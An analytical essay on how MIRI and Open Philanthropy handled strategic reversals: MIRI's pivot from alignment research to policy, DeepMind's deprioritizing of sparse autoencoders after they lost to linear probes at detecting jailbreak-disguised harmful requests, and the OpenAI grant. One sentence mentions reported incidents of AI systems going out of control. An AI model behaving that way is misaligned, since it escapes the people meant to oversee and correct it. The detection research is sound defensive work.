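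The post was hard to interpret because it appeared on April Fools' Day. It ended with a question about whether it was a joke, and the answer partly implied that it was. A MIRI employee later explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares both endorsed, that only the title and that last answer were jokes. The employee said that much of MIRI's research leadership did think survival very unlikely and would make decisions accordingly, but that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and its researchers were not all equally gloomy. In a survey a year earlier, the five who responded had put the danger at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

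Some readers had taken the title literally. One asked, "completely seriously", how people could help now that MIRI had changed to the Death with Dignity strategy. Another, in a long exchange with the MIRI employee, complained that the confusion should surprise nobody, since the post contained jokes about which parts were jokes. This reader thought Yudkowsky had not explained why he had become so pessimistic. The reader added that Yudkowsky seemed to expect nearly all other approaches to fail but had not told the people working on them what to do instead, and that some of them felt "hung out to dry". The reader had suspected that MIRI itself had no idea where it was going.

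The employee pointed to the long discussions MIRI had been publishing to explain its thinking, and objected that people shouldn't hold alarming views to a stricter standard than reassuring ones. That objection is right about probabilities, but the complaint was mostly about MIRI's strategy as a charity, and the employee agreed that MIRI was overdue for a post setting out that strategy. MIRI published such a post 21 months later, when it put policy ahead of research.

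In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, LessWrong user landfish thought most of Yudkowsky's April Fools' Day post was serious, having heard him say nearly all of it on other days. landfish thought the strategy was sound but the slogan demoralizing, and preferred an idea from card games, where a losing player works out which unlikely draws could still win and prepares for them. landfish had also spoken to a leading alignment researcher who had become less motivated because Yudkowsky kept saying that every plan would fail. Other commenters worried that the card-game slogan would encourage reckless schemes, because in real life nobody knows which unlikely events could lead to success.

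The post was a poor way to announce anything about an organization, because Yudkowsky gave his own view under a headline about MIRI and published it on April Fools' Day, when readers expect false headlines. He was partly responsible for any later disagreement about when MIRI gave up on solving alignment itself.

### A reversal with published evidence

In March 2025, a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave lower priority to research on sparse autoencoders, a tool in which it had invested heavily, and published the experiments behind the decision. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to understand an AI model by examining its internal workings.

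When a language model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number in the list rarely corresponds to one idea. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. If x is the list of activations, the autoencoder produces the approximation

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

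Here each d is a dictionary entry (also a list of numbers), each f is how strongly that entry is active, and b is a constant. Training reduces the difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty for each nonzero f, so only a few entries are active at once. Researchers hope that each entry will match an idea people recognize, such as "violence" or "a question".

Nobody has a list of the true ideas inside a language model, so researchers can't check a dictionary directly. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that good dictionaries should help with some practical task. They chose detecting harmful requests, including those disguised with jailbreaks (wording that tricks a model into answering). They compared the dictionaries with a linear probe, which learns a weighted sum of the raw activations from labelled examples. The team ran harmful and harmless prompts through one of Google's Gemma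 models and recorded the activations. They trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 examples, then tested them on 3,850 others with unfamiliar sources and jailbreaks. They expected the dictionaries to do better on the second set, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful ideas should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

The opposite happened. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar examples and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones, on a scale where 1.0 means it always ranks a harmful request above a harmless one and 0.5 is guessing. The best single dictionary entry did much worse. Detectors that combined several entries did well on familiar examples but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team wondered whether it had trained its dictionaries on the wrong sort of text, so it trained them further on chat conversations, which closed only about half the gap. A probe given the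 autoencoder's approximation instead of the original activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar examples, so the approximation was losing relevant information.

Smith and colleagues included evidence against their own conclusion. The dictionaries had exposed a flaw in the data: only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could identify them by their question marks alone. Fixing this also helped the linear probe, which made the comparison slightly unfair to the dictionaries. The team said that one disappointing result wouldn't have been enough to change course, and that similar results elsewhere had influenced the decision. It still thought the tool was useful for exploring strange behaviour in models, and would consider returning to it if researchers made significant progress on its main weaknesses.

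The team was no more certain than Soares about the cause. Its possible explanations included that "harmful intent" may not break down into a few simple ideas and that the dictionaries may lack the right entries, and it guessed that several were true at once. Being unable to explain a failure is therefore not a sign of concealment. But other researchers could argue with DeepMind's reasoning, unlike MIRI's. One critic replied that the experiment had really tested whether detectors work better when they rely on a few understandable ideas, which is a question about interpretability in general. The critic added that there had never been much reason to expect a good result on this task.

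Publishing was also an easier decision for DeepMind than for MIRI. DeepMind was giving up part of one team's work, the experiments were inexpensive, and a paper about detecting harmful requests is unlikely to help anyone build a dangerous system. MIRI was giving up its main project and feared that the details could do harm, which justifies keeping some of them private, but hardly all.

Two members of the DeepMind team, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on a parallel study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at a major machine-learning conference. It found that simple methods could match the dictionaries even at tasks where the dictionaries had looked promising, such as spotting bad data, though it didn't rule out other uses. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers admitted that they had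 wanted the dictionaries to outperform simpler methods. Encouraging results had repeatedly misled them at first, then disappeared once they looked hard for a strong rival method.

With two authors in common, that study isn't an independent check. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues provided one in February 2026 with *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built artificial data with known true features, so they could score the dictionaries directly, and found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

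## MIRI turns to policy and public communication

MIRI had given up its main project and needed a new purpose, whereas DeepMind's interpretability team could drop one tool and carry on with interpretability. During 2023 MIRI moved into policy and public communication, where it had little experience, and it announced the change in January 2024. People who took MIRI seriously did so mostly because of its long record of thinking about alignment. That record now included a large failure, and even the best of it was weak evidence that MIRI could persuade politicians.

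### The January 2024 update

Bourgon wrote the update as MIRI's new chief executive. He said the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. Most of MIRI's researchers had answered a poll the previous autumn about when AI with broadly human abilities would arrive, and their median answer was nine years. MIRI had therefore set itself these objectives:

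- **Policy:** an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better and can keep them away from malicious or careless users.
- **Communication:** explaining the danger to a broad audience, mainly in support of the policy goal.
- **Research:** some continued alignment research, with lower expectations, plus research that helps the other two.

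Bourgon expected policy and communication to come before research. If governments wouldn't agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them to at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later.

MIRI had long considered a technical solution much more promising than a worldwide halt, because it thought the obstacles to a halt were so great. The public discussion that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 changed its leaders' minds. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and the article was the most-read page on the magazine's website for a week. It also prompted worried questions at a White House press briefing, according to Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter. That December Bourgon was one of sixteen people at a US Senate forum, which Majority Leader Chuck Schumer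 opened by asking everyone how likely an AI doomsday was.

Bourgon wrote that policy work seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knew of looked worse. The update included a dissent from a staff member who thought research was still what MIRI did best in the medium to long term. The dissenter expected more from influencing decision-makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from regulation in the next one to three years. Because this prediction has a time frame, people can use it later to decide whose judgment to trust.

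### Failure and changed circumstances

The update admits failure in two places. Bourgon quoted Soares's 2020 verdict on the research MIRI had begun in 2017, and he wrote that nobody, including MIRI, had made much progress relative to what was needed. In another update in December 2024, MIRI said that its research and the wider field's had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". Neither update admits error, because neither says that MIRI should have known better. Both also describe the failure as the whole field's. That may well be true, but it is also convenient for MIRI, because few people will blame it for a failure that everyone shared.

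The rest of the explanation is about changes in circumstances that anyone can check. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, were more impressive than some people at MIRI had expected, which suggested there was less time left for research. Prominent scientists had also begun to publicly warn of extinction.

MIRI also said that the public and policymakers were more receptive than it had expected. People may have changed, or MIRI may have misjudged them from the start. Before 2023 it had spoken mainly to technical audiences, so it had little evidence about anyone else. ChatGPT surely made the danger easier to imagine, but if ordinary people would have listened in 2015, MIRI made an error that it didn't acknowledge in the update. A LessWrong user came close to this point in a comment on MIRI's newsletter in mid-2024, asking for a postmortem on its 2013 decision to turn to technical research.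 The user wondered how much leverage MIRI might have had as an advocate if it had never sold its conference, the Singularity Summit.

### A deliberately blunt message

On 29 May 2024 MIRI published a communications strategy aimed at convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide (MIRI, 2024). Gretta Duleba, the communications manager, wrote that politicians would pass strong enough laws only if they really understood that misaligned smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone, including their own children. MIRI planned to address policymakers and their staff first, then their advisers, especially on national security, and the voters they want to please.

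Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic, to stay within the range of respectable opinion and to save up credibility. She refused, writing that plenty of other organizations already did that, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. She thought audiences had become numb to ordinary political talk, and that only the full message could win measures as drastic as those MIRI wanted. In her view, MIRI might lose some invitations in the short term but would keep its reputation for straight talking.

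Duleba was betting that MIRI could gain credibility by being candid rather than by being right, which is how researchers earn trust. MIRI's record of being right was now mixed, but candid advocates can earn some trust even from people who think they are mistaken. MIRI may be sacrificing less for this candour than it seems to, though. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* later observed that MIRI and its more moderate allies both say what they honestly believe, and that each side also happens to think its own style is better publicity.

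Duleba wanted technical readers to keep holding MIRI to a high standard, and some of the first commenters held its past record against its new work. One put the chance of extinction below 20%, whereas several people at MIRI seemed to put it above 80%. This critic complained that in 20 years MIRI had made no major prediction that events had confirmed. Another wrote that Yudkowsky had mocked the approach behind today's systems and had repeatedly played down the importance of computing power. A defender replied that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it, just as scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 but not the weather in two months. Someone else pointed out that a forecast for 2100 nearly always comes with forecasts for 2040 and 2070.

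### What happened to the research staff

In January Bourgon had written that MIRI would continue its alignment research programmes and expand the research team. Instead, MIRI made deep cuts. *MIRI's May 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) announced the end of the Visible Thoughts Project, which had offered more than $1 million for a new kind of data set for training models to show more of their inner workings. At the end of June the Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, left MIRI.

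MIRI said that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that its work would produce useful results in time. Senior leaders had considered redirecting the team or making it an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella before deciding on "parting ways". abramdemski (2024), a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team, and reported having been out of work for over a month with no funding yet. Arguing about the decision, and later looking for jobs and grants, had taken up much of that year's research time.

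Agent foundations had survived the reversal of 2020, and MIRI had singled out some of the team's work that year. So the researchers who lost their jobs were not from the programme that had failed, while Soares and Yudkowsky, who had led MIRI into that programme, kept their influence. Anyone who holds the accountability view would think the wrong people had lost out. MIRI could answer that it was closing work in which it no longer had enough hope, not punishing anybody.

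One LessWrong user had drafted an open letter against the decision, but after talking to the team concluded that its members would be better off in an organization that believed in their research. Another didn't understand why MIRI would stop sponsoring research on problems that somebody would have to solve during a pause, since the benefit of a pause is the extra time. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in this branch.

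### How forum users received the pivot

Most commenters on the January update welcomed it, and several admired MIRI's humility in giving its own research lower priority. But one who called the change rational and humble also said they had wanted it from MIRI for some time, so they were praising the new position at least as much as the willingness to change.

The same reader wondered how staff hired for technical knowledge and optimism about alignment would cope with policy work. Another asked how confident MIRI was that a research organization could make any difference in policy. Duleba acknowledged that MIRI was fairly new to communications and policy and was probably making mistakes. MIRI's charitable status also restricts its political work, though one user pointed out that it could set up a sister organization without the same limits. A commenter who had heard Bourgon on a politics podcast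 was reassured by how grounded he sounded and hoped Yudkowsky would learn to sound more like him.

Commenters also disagreed about where MIRI should publish. One asked how posting on LessWrong fitted with the need to convince a much wider audience, when MIRI could be writing for journals or newspapers. A defender said that academic publishing takes ten to a hundred times as long as placing an article in the press, and that forum posts reach decision-makers surprisingly often. A critic replied that this reach is not necessarily good, because journals use expert reviewers, whereas forum voters may not be able to tell a sound argument from a convincing one. The critic added that MIRI had held its views for decades, so lack of time was a poor excuse. The critics had the stronger case, because a politician who can't judge an argument needs some other sign that it is sound, and votes from MIRI's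 admirers are not a reliable one.

The harshest commenter thought the pivot would probably do net harm. The commenter said that the people applauding it had no political power but might have been useful in technical research, and predicted that MIRI would gain little influence and would mainly dissuade people from doing that research.

One critic questioned MIRI's honesty, welcoming the new strategy as an improvement on a "deceptively dignified and misrepresentative resignation to death", a jibe at Yudkowsky's 2022 post "Death with Dignity". A few days later the critic apologized for the nastiness but left the comment up. Readers had downvoted it overall, but more had marked agreement than disagreement. The critic took this to mean that almost as many people distrusted MIRI's public statements as trusted them. This confused Bourgon, because in his experience people usually thought MIRI candid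 whether or not they liked it. He considered the 2022 post needlessly confusing but not dishonest. Neither had good evidence. The critic relied on a few votes on a sarcastic comment, which prove very little, and people who distrusted MIRI were unlikely to tell Bourgon, its chief executive.

### A quiet year and a governance team

For most of 2024, MIRI had little public work for people to judge. Its communications team started the year with two people. Late in the year, a forum user called Roko asked what MIRI had done in the past twelve months, having found only a 2018 workshop and some older papers on its website. A member of the communications team admitted on LessWrong that MIRI's public output had been "quite small", and staff explained that they had spent the year hiring and preparing longer projects. When someone complained that the December update gave donors few details, the reply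 was that donors could reasonably wait until MIRI made a proper appeal. Sceptics should approve of that reply because it lets donors judge MIRI by its results.

The technical governance team began with two researchers, and Stewart reported plans for five to eight by the end of 2024. The team works out how governments could stop frontier AI development and check that others had stopped too. In *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), an interview in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, Soares explained that training a frontier model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. He wants the United States and China to treat such chips like the material for nuclear weapons, with known locations and international monitoring. He thinks an agreement between those two countries would be enough to stop any company or third country from reaching superintelligence by itself.

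In 2025 the team published a sample treaty and a comparison of four possible government responses to advanced AI. The team concluded that only a halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. MIRI had already committed itself to a halt, so outsiders have particular reason to check the team's argument. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) lists six new papers by the team for a workshop at a major machine-learning conference, which partly addresses the complaint about forums. MIRI also says that people in government and at think tanks find the team's work useful, and that some call it the best of its kind, but it doesn't name them.

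### The book and its reviewers

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) presented MIRI's argument to general readers. The 2024 strategy had listed a short book for the public and a detailed online reference among several projects MIRI was considering, and MIRI later produced both.

The book went on sale on 16 September 2025. It reached seventh place on the *New York Times* combined print and e-book nonfiction list and eighth on the hardcover list. Users discussing *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* weren't sure what the ranking meant, and one noted that the book had few Amazon reviews for a bestseller. MIRI (2026) said the book might not have made the list without the help of existing supporters. It cost MIRI far more to produce and promote than it earned, though profit was never the aim. By mid-2026 it was available in seven other languages.

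Some prominent people with no obvious tie to MIRI endorsed it, including a retired three-star general, several former White House national security directors and the economist Ben Bernanke. Soares also gave an interview to The American Conservative's *TAC Right Now*, whose audience is very different from LessWrong's.

Critical reviewers attacked the book's argument, its writing and sometimes Yudkowsky's associations. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* (2025) ran under a line dismissing the book as "third-rate sci-fi", yet its reviewer said Yudkowsky couldn't be ignored because of his early interest in superintelligence and his influence on the founders of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The reviewer also mentioned that Yudkowsky's fiction had inspired both the leader of an alleged murder cult and a woman involved in the collapse of a cryptocurrency business. Transformer's *Book Review* described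 his career as a Greek tragedy in which he tried to build superhuman AI, then warned against it and found that his warnings excited people as well as frightening them. Its reviewer wanted the book to be a wake-up call but found it a chore to read. Arc's reviewer thought the authors had played down their hope that humans would eventually re-engineer themselves.

None of these complaints is about the failed research programme. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) came closest by opening with the "Death with Dignity" post. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* treated the author's history as irrelevant, because all that mattered was whether the book was right.

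One publication, Exame, treated the history as evidence for MIRI. It wrote that the warning carries more weight because it comes from an insider, who spent about a decade on the technical problem before abandoning that route with the book. The argument has some merit, since when able people try hard to solve a problem and can't, that is some evidence that the problem is hard. But Soares had said in 2020 that he didn't know whether the programme failed because of the problem itself, the theory or MIRI's execution, and only the first of these would support the warning.

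In *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an EA Forum member wrote that they had looked forward to a clear explanation of the danger from someone with over twenty years in the field, but were disappointed.

The most damaging criticism of MIRI's judgment came from Collier, who wrote in *More Was Possible* that the book's biggest weakness was that its authors are "persistently unable to update their priors". In 2008 Yudkowsky pictured AI as hand-written code and expected little from neural networks. He has since admitted that mistake, but Collier argued that MIRI's conclusions haven't changed at all, even though AI systems now work in a completely different way. MIRI may change its strategy readily, as the credit view recommends, and still be slow to revise the theory behind all its strategies.

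A MIRI employee answered this charge under the 2025 fundraising post. Yudkowsky's guesses about how people would build AI never mattered to the main argument, the employee wrote, because any system capable enough to do what people want would be extremely hard to make safe. Everyone knows a strong chess program will win, even though nobody can predict its moves. A critic replied that "hard to make safe" is a much weaker claim than "everyone dies", and that the stronger claim depends on how real systems work. The critic is right about that, and the chess comparison doesn't support the stronger claim, because people are confident in chess programs after watching them win many thousands of games.

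Collier also made a concession. In her reply to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she withdrew her description of how suddenly Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to improve itself, but she still thought their scenario required a radical break between the first human-level AI and everything before it.

Asked which failures had been justifiable, the same MIRI employee said that a research push, which the employee dated to 2020 and 2021, had been "absolutely the right bet" but had produced essentially nothing. By contrast, the employee said, the agent foundations work and the book had both clearly succeeded. The employee was frank about the push's result, but readers have only the employee's word that its odds were good.

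### Whether the donors followed

In December 2024 MIRI said it didn't know how many of the funders who had supported its alignment research would pay for communications and policy. Its fundraiser a year later showed that some would. Returning donors supplied 62% of the $1.8 million that individuals gave, or about $1.1 million, nearly twice what the whole 2019 fundraiser raised. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another backer from the research years, added $1.6 million in matching money. Moskovitz, whose fortune had paid for much of the old research through Open Philanthropy, then gave $10 million.

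The new money roughly tripled MIRI's reserves, and more than three-quarters of it came from previous supporters. This is good evidence that the failure didn't ruin MIRI's credibility with them. It doesn't show that the admission helped, because these donors had also watched AI improve for three years and may just have become more worried. Some earlier supporters gave nothing. MIRI counted 155 returning donors, compared with 259 donors in the 2019 fundraiser alone, though it now counts all anonymous donors as one.

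### Policymakers, and what MIRI can't claim

Some of MIRI's access to politicians came before it announced its reversal in January 2024. Yudkowsky's *Time* article and Bourgon's invitation to the Senate both date from 2023, so neither resulted from the announcement. Later contacts include an invitation for a MIRI researcher to speak to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers about checking compliance with AI agreements. In its accounts of these contacts, MIRI doesn't mention any official raising the failed research, either as an objection or as a reason to listen. Officials may not know about the research, or may not care about it.

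By late 2026 some American politicians wanted much the same thing as MIRI. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, who cited warnings from engineers and scientists at the leading AI companies and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. MIRI may have influenced these politicians, or the people they listen to, but nobody can trace how much.

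MIRI itself linked the new public conversation to events it did not control, including a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, calls by company leaders and employees for a possible slowdown, and incidents in which AI systems went out of control. A critic commenting under MIRI's newsletter in 2024 had expected something like this, arguing that MIRI would reach its goal only if some alarming event convinced far more people of the danger, in which case its advocacy might make no difference. MIRI would reply that somebody has to have a treaty ready when such an event happens. That is a good reason to write one, but it makes MIRI's contribution even harder to measure.

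There is still no treaty or American law that would bring about a halt. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that four in five Americans want AI safety rules even if they slow development. Wiblin thinks a strong law would be difficult to pass after the November 2026 elections, because overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. The MIRI staff member who dissented in January 2024 was therefore right not to expect much from regulation within three years. The dissenter's hope of influencing people at AI companies also looks better now that some company leaders have called for a slowdown, though MIRI's public campaign may have helped prompt those calls.

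The prediction that MIRI would put people off technical research is the hardest to check, because people who read the book leave no record of deciding for or against studying alignment.

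## Open Philanthropy and its grant to OpenAI

Unlike MIRI, which announced both of its changes of direction, Open Philanthropy never announced one about OpenAI. It made a $30 million grant in 2017 and did not renew it, and Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. Karnofsky and Moskovitz both defended the grant when asked, though critics often treat it as a known mistake. The only evidence of whether Open Philanthropy changed its mind is a few remarks and its later spending.

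### What Open Philanthropy expected for its money

In early 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit just over a year old that worked mostly on making AI more capable. It approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed a partnership and a grant of $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend as it liked. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

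Open Philanthropy thought the money alone would probably do some good, but it wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It reasoned that if someone built transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) within 20 years, the leading developers would have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing the risk. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind best combined leading research, top researchers and an explicit aim of building such AI. It expected close involvement with one of them to make safety research more respectable, improve safety researchers' career prospects and teach Open Philanthropy how the field worked. It also distrusted plans that looked ten or more years ahead, so it preferred an adaptable relationship over a bet on one line of research.

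Part of this reasoning has held up very well, because Open Philanthropy identified OpenAI as a future leader more than five years before ChatGPT. It had less reason to expect to influence OpenAI, because it described no conditions that OpenAI had to meet to receive the later instalments. It relied on agreement instead, calling OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned with us". The two organizations at first disagreed about whether distributing AI widely would make it safer. By 2017, Open Philanthropy no longer saw a clear disagreement, though it said it wouldn't be surprised by new ones.

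Open Philanthropy chose OpenAI and DeepMind based largely on the views of its technical advisers, two of whom were the OpenAI researchers who shared a house with Karnofsky. OpenAI's staff also reviewed Open Philanthropy's public explanation before it appeared, which would have made it awkward to publish serious doubts about OpenAI's leaders. The advisers were right about which organizations would matter, but a funder in this position should have wanted a second opinion on whether OpenAI's leaders would keep listening. Open Philanthropy talked to other safety organizations and AI labs first but did not publish what they said.

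### The review

Open Philanthropy planned to ask later whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did or to Open Philanthropy's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading research groups, and how far Open Philanthropy agreed with OpenAI's leaders about the main risks. It planned an informal review every year and a deeper one after three years, when it would consider renewing the grant. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI appeared to be "a significant positive force" for reducing risk, or Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one.

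The deeper review was due in 2020. In *Did OpenPhil ever publish their in-depth review of their three-year OpenAI grant?*, Magnuson (2022) reported finding no such review on Open Philanthropy's website or the EA Forum, and nobody who replied could point to one. Magnuson also found no later grants to OpenAI and speculated that Open Philanthropy must have decided OpenAI was not a significant positive force.

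Neel Nanda suggested a simpler explanation for the lack of further grants. In 2019, two years into the grant, OpenAI had set up a capped-profit company and could then raise money from investors, so charitable money would have made much less difference. Magnuson answered that this raised more questions, including what had become of a gift to a nonprofit once the recipient turned to profit. *Change agents*, a late 2025 Forbes India profile of Tuna and Moskovitz, partly answers that question by reporting that neither the couple nor their foundation owns a stake in OpenAI.

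Open Philanthropy had said it planned to review the grant as part of considering renewal, but had not promised to publish the review. It may have done the review privately, or seen no need for it once OpenAI had investors. One forum user recalled hearing Ajeya Cotra say that the board seat had led to positive changes she couldn't discuss because of a nondisclosure agreement, and that in retrospect she didn't consider the grant a bad decision. If this recollection is accurate, someone at Open Philanthropy had assessed the results.

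Directors usually owe confidentiality to the organization they govern, so Open Philanthropy had chosen a form of influence it could never fully report on. That reasonably excuses leaving out the details but not complete silence, because Open Philanthropy could have said, without revealing anything about OpenAI, whether it would make the same grant again. The second of its three questions has an obvious answer, since OpenAI remained a leader. Outsiders still have no documented answer to the first, which mattered most to the original case for the grant.

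### Karnofsky and Moskovitz defend the grant

Karnofsky discussed the grant on a podcast before the board crisis of November 2023. In the show notes for the episode, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Patel promises an answer to whether Karnofsky regrets the grant. In the interview, Patel asked the milder question of how Karnofsky thinks about the risk that some of his giving does harm.

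Karnofsky said Open Philanthropy tries hard not to act on a theory that is badly wrong "in a way that we could have known" with a little more homework. This is close to the test for an admission of error, but he didn't say the grant had failed it. He disagreed that the grant was an example of net harm, though he added "but I don't know". He accepted that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad, all else equal. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and cared more about the dangers than whatever company would probably have existed in its place. He also distinguished the grant from OpenAI's overall record, because much of the grant's purpose had been to take part in early decisions.

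His overall verdict is unclear because the published transcript is garbled. According to the transcript, he said he doesn't look back on the grant as one of Open Philanthropy's better ones, "not one of the worse ones". He probably said that he *does* look back on it as one of the better ones, which would fit the rest of his answer. The sentence is therefore weak evidence for either critics or defenders of the grant.

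Earlier in the interview, Karnofsky described his job as finding ten things to do and letting nine fail embarrassingly, in the hope that the tenth succeeds enough to make up for them. A funder who works like this will make many failed grants even with excellent judgment, but can also use the policy to excuse any particular failure. Writing down in advance what success would look like helps, and Open Philanthropy did so in 2017, which makes the lack of published answers more frustrating.

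Moskovitz gave the most detailed defence, in a comment under the EA Forum question about what had become of the board seat. He said he wasn't sure what he could legally share, and that it is hard to show what difference any one director makes. Speaking generally, he said Karnofsky had made room for concerns about safety and governance and encouraged other leaders to spend time on them.

Moskovitz thought critics were assuming that OpenAI might never have got started without the grant, a possibility he put at "effectively 0%". He had gone back to messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky. He thought that without the grant, OpenAI's funds would have run out earlier, so it would most likely have raised money and created its for-profit company sooner. The original donors might also have given more. He hoped the grant had slowed AI progress, and was quite sceptical that it had sped it up.

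A forum user replied that most critics didn't assume OpenAI would have failed without the grant. They thought it would have had less money or accepted worse terms from investors, either of which might have slowed it down. The user also wondered why OpenAI would give up a board seat if it had a less demanding alternative. Moskovitz answered that young organizations routinely offer seats to their major backers. He recalled that Sam Altman, then co-chair of OpenAI's board, had been relaxed about whether the offer was accepted.

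If Moskovitz is right, the grant probably didn't speed OpenAI up enough to do much harm. But it also would have given Open Philanthropy little power over OpenAI, which could easily have done without the $10 million a year. Karnofsky would have had to rely on persuasion. In 2017, Open Philanthropy had even counted OpenAI's other funding as an advantage, because it was wary of supplying too much of any grantee's budget.

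### The urn model

Another forum critic argued that the money might have mattered even though OpenAI would have existed without it. The critic said frontier research is unpredictable and compared it to drawing balls from an urn. In this hypothetical, each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract much bigger investors, so more money buys more chances at such a model.

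With n draws, the chance of at least one winning ball is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Thirty draws give a 26% chance. If OpenAI already has enough money for n draws, the grant adds 0.26 × 0.99ⁿ to its chance of a winning ball, because the extra draws only matter when all the others fail.

| Other draws OpenAI can afford | Chance without the grant | Chance with the grant | Added by the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 26% | 26 points |
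| 100 | 63.4% | 72.9% | 9.5 points |
| 300 | 95.1% | 96.4% | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 99.997% | 0.001 points |

The critic admitted that the effect would be small if OpenAI had access to much more than $30 million. Moskovitz called the urn a bad analogy. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, a company that did little except research for most of its history, and had watched it raise money repeatedly because investors liked the story and saw smaller milestones. He argued that an organization that runs short needs somebody willing to replace the missing $30 million, perhaps at a lower valuation, rather than a winning ball worth $1 billion. He added that OpenAI's original backers had in theory promised up to $1 billion.

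So the argument depends mostly on how much other money OpenAI could have raised. If the $1 billion was available, the bottom row of the table applies and the grant hardly mattered. But TechStory, citing tax filings, reports that donors gave the OpenAI nonprofit only $133.2 million from its founding through 2021, most of it before the for-profit company existed. If that total includes Open Philanthropy's $30 million, the grant was nearly a quarter of all donations, and everyone else gave about $103 million, which is close to the row with 100 other draws. The grant was also not much smaller than the $38 million that Elon Musk says he contributed between 2016 and 2020, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake*.

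OpenAI's nonprofit had $51 million in expenses in 2018, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), so $10 million from Open Philanthropy would have covered about a fifth of them. Musk's donations may also have been unreliable in those years. When he sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission, OpenAI's lawyer told the jury in 2026 that Musk had stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million in the middle of talks about OpenAI's future, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The lawyer was arguing against Musk, but if he was right, OpenAI lost $20 million a year at a time when it had few large donors.

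Other evidence from the trial supports Moskovitz. In 2017, the year of the grant, the founders were already considering a for-profit subsidiary to pay for research, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. They wanted enough money to compete with Google. Without the grant's $10 million a year, OpenAI would probably have tried to set up the subsidiary sooner. Nobody knows how investors would have responded to a younger OpenAI with less to show, and Moskovitz can't support this part of his account with old messages.

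The urn model also ignores timing. Suppose OpenAI was sure to draw a winning ball eventually. It would need 100 draws on average, which would take about 2.0 years at $51 million a year and 2.4 years at $41 million. The grant would then bring success forward by nearly six months without changing the probability of eventual success. The critic made up the 1%, so the six months is only an illustration. But people who worry about the speed of AI progress care about when a breakthrough happens as well as whether it does, and the grant's effect on the probability of eventual success is a poor measure of its effect on timing.

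### Endorsement and recruits

Some forum users thought the money was the least important part of the grant. One defender called the grant quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had ever made, because the seat had made OpenAI easier to influence and led it to emphasize alignment more. The defender thought the main possible harm was that Open Philanthropy had implicitly endorsed OpenAI, leading people who cared about AI safety to work there and make it more capable. The defender guessed that such people had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. The grant wasn't responsible for most of them being there, and the defender thought their influence and safety research had probably outweighed the harm.

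A critic replied that if the acceleration was anywhere near that large, the grant looked even worse. The defender had earlier said that making the race 0.001% faster would be an amazingly good trade for making OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, while accepting that the true acceleration was probably far greater. The critic would have been wary even of a 0.1% acceleration, but admitted being uncertain enough for a decent counterargument to reverse that view. Neither had any measurements, but they agreed fairly well on what the answer depended on.

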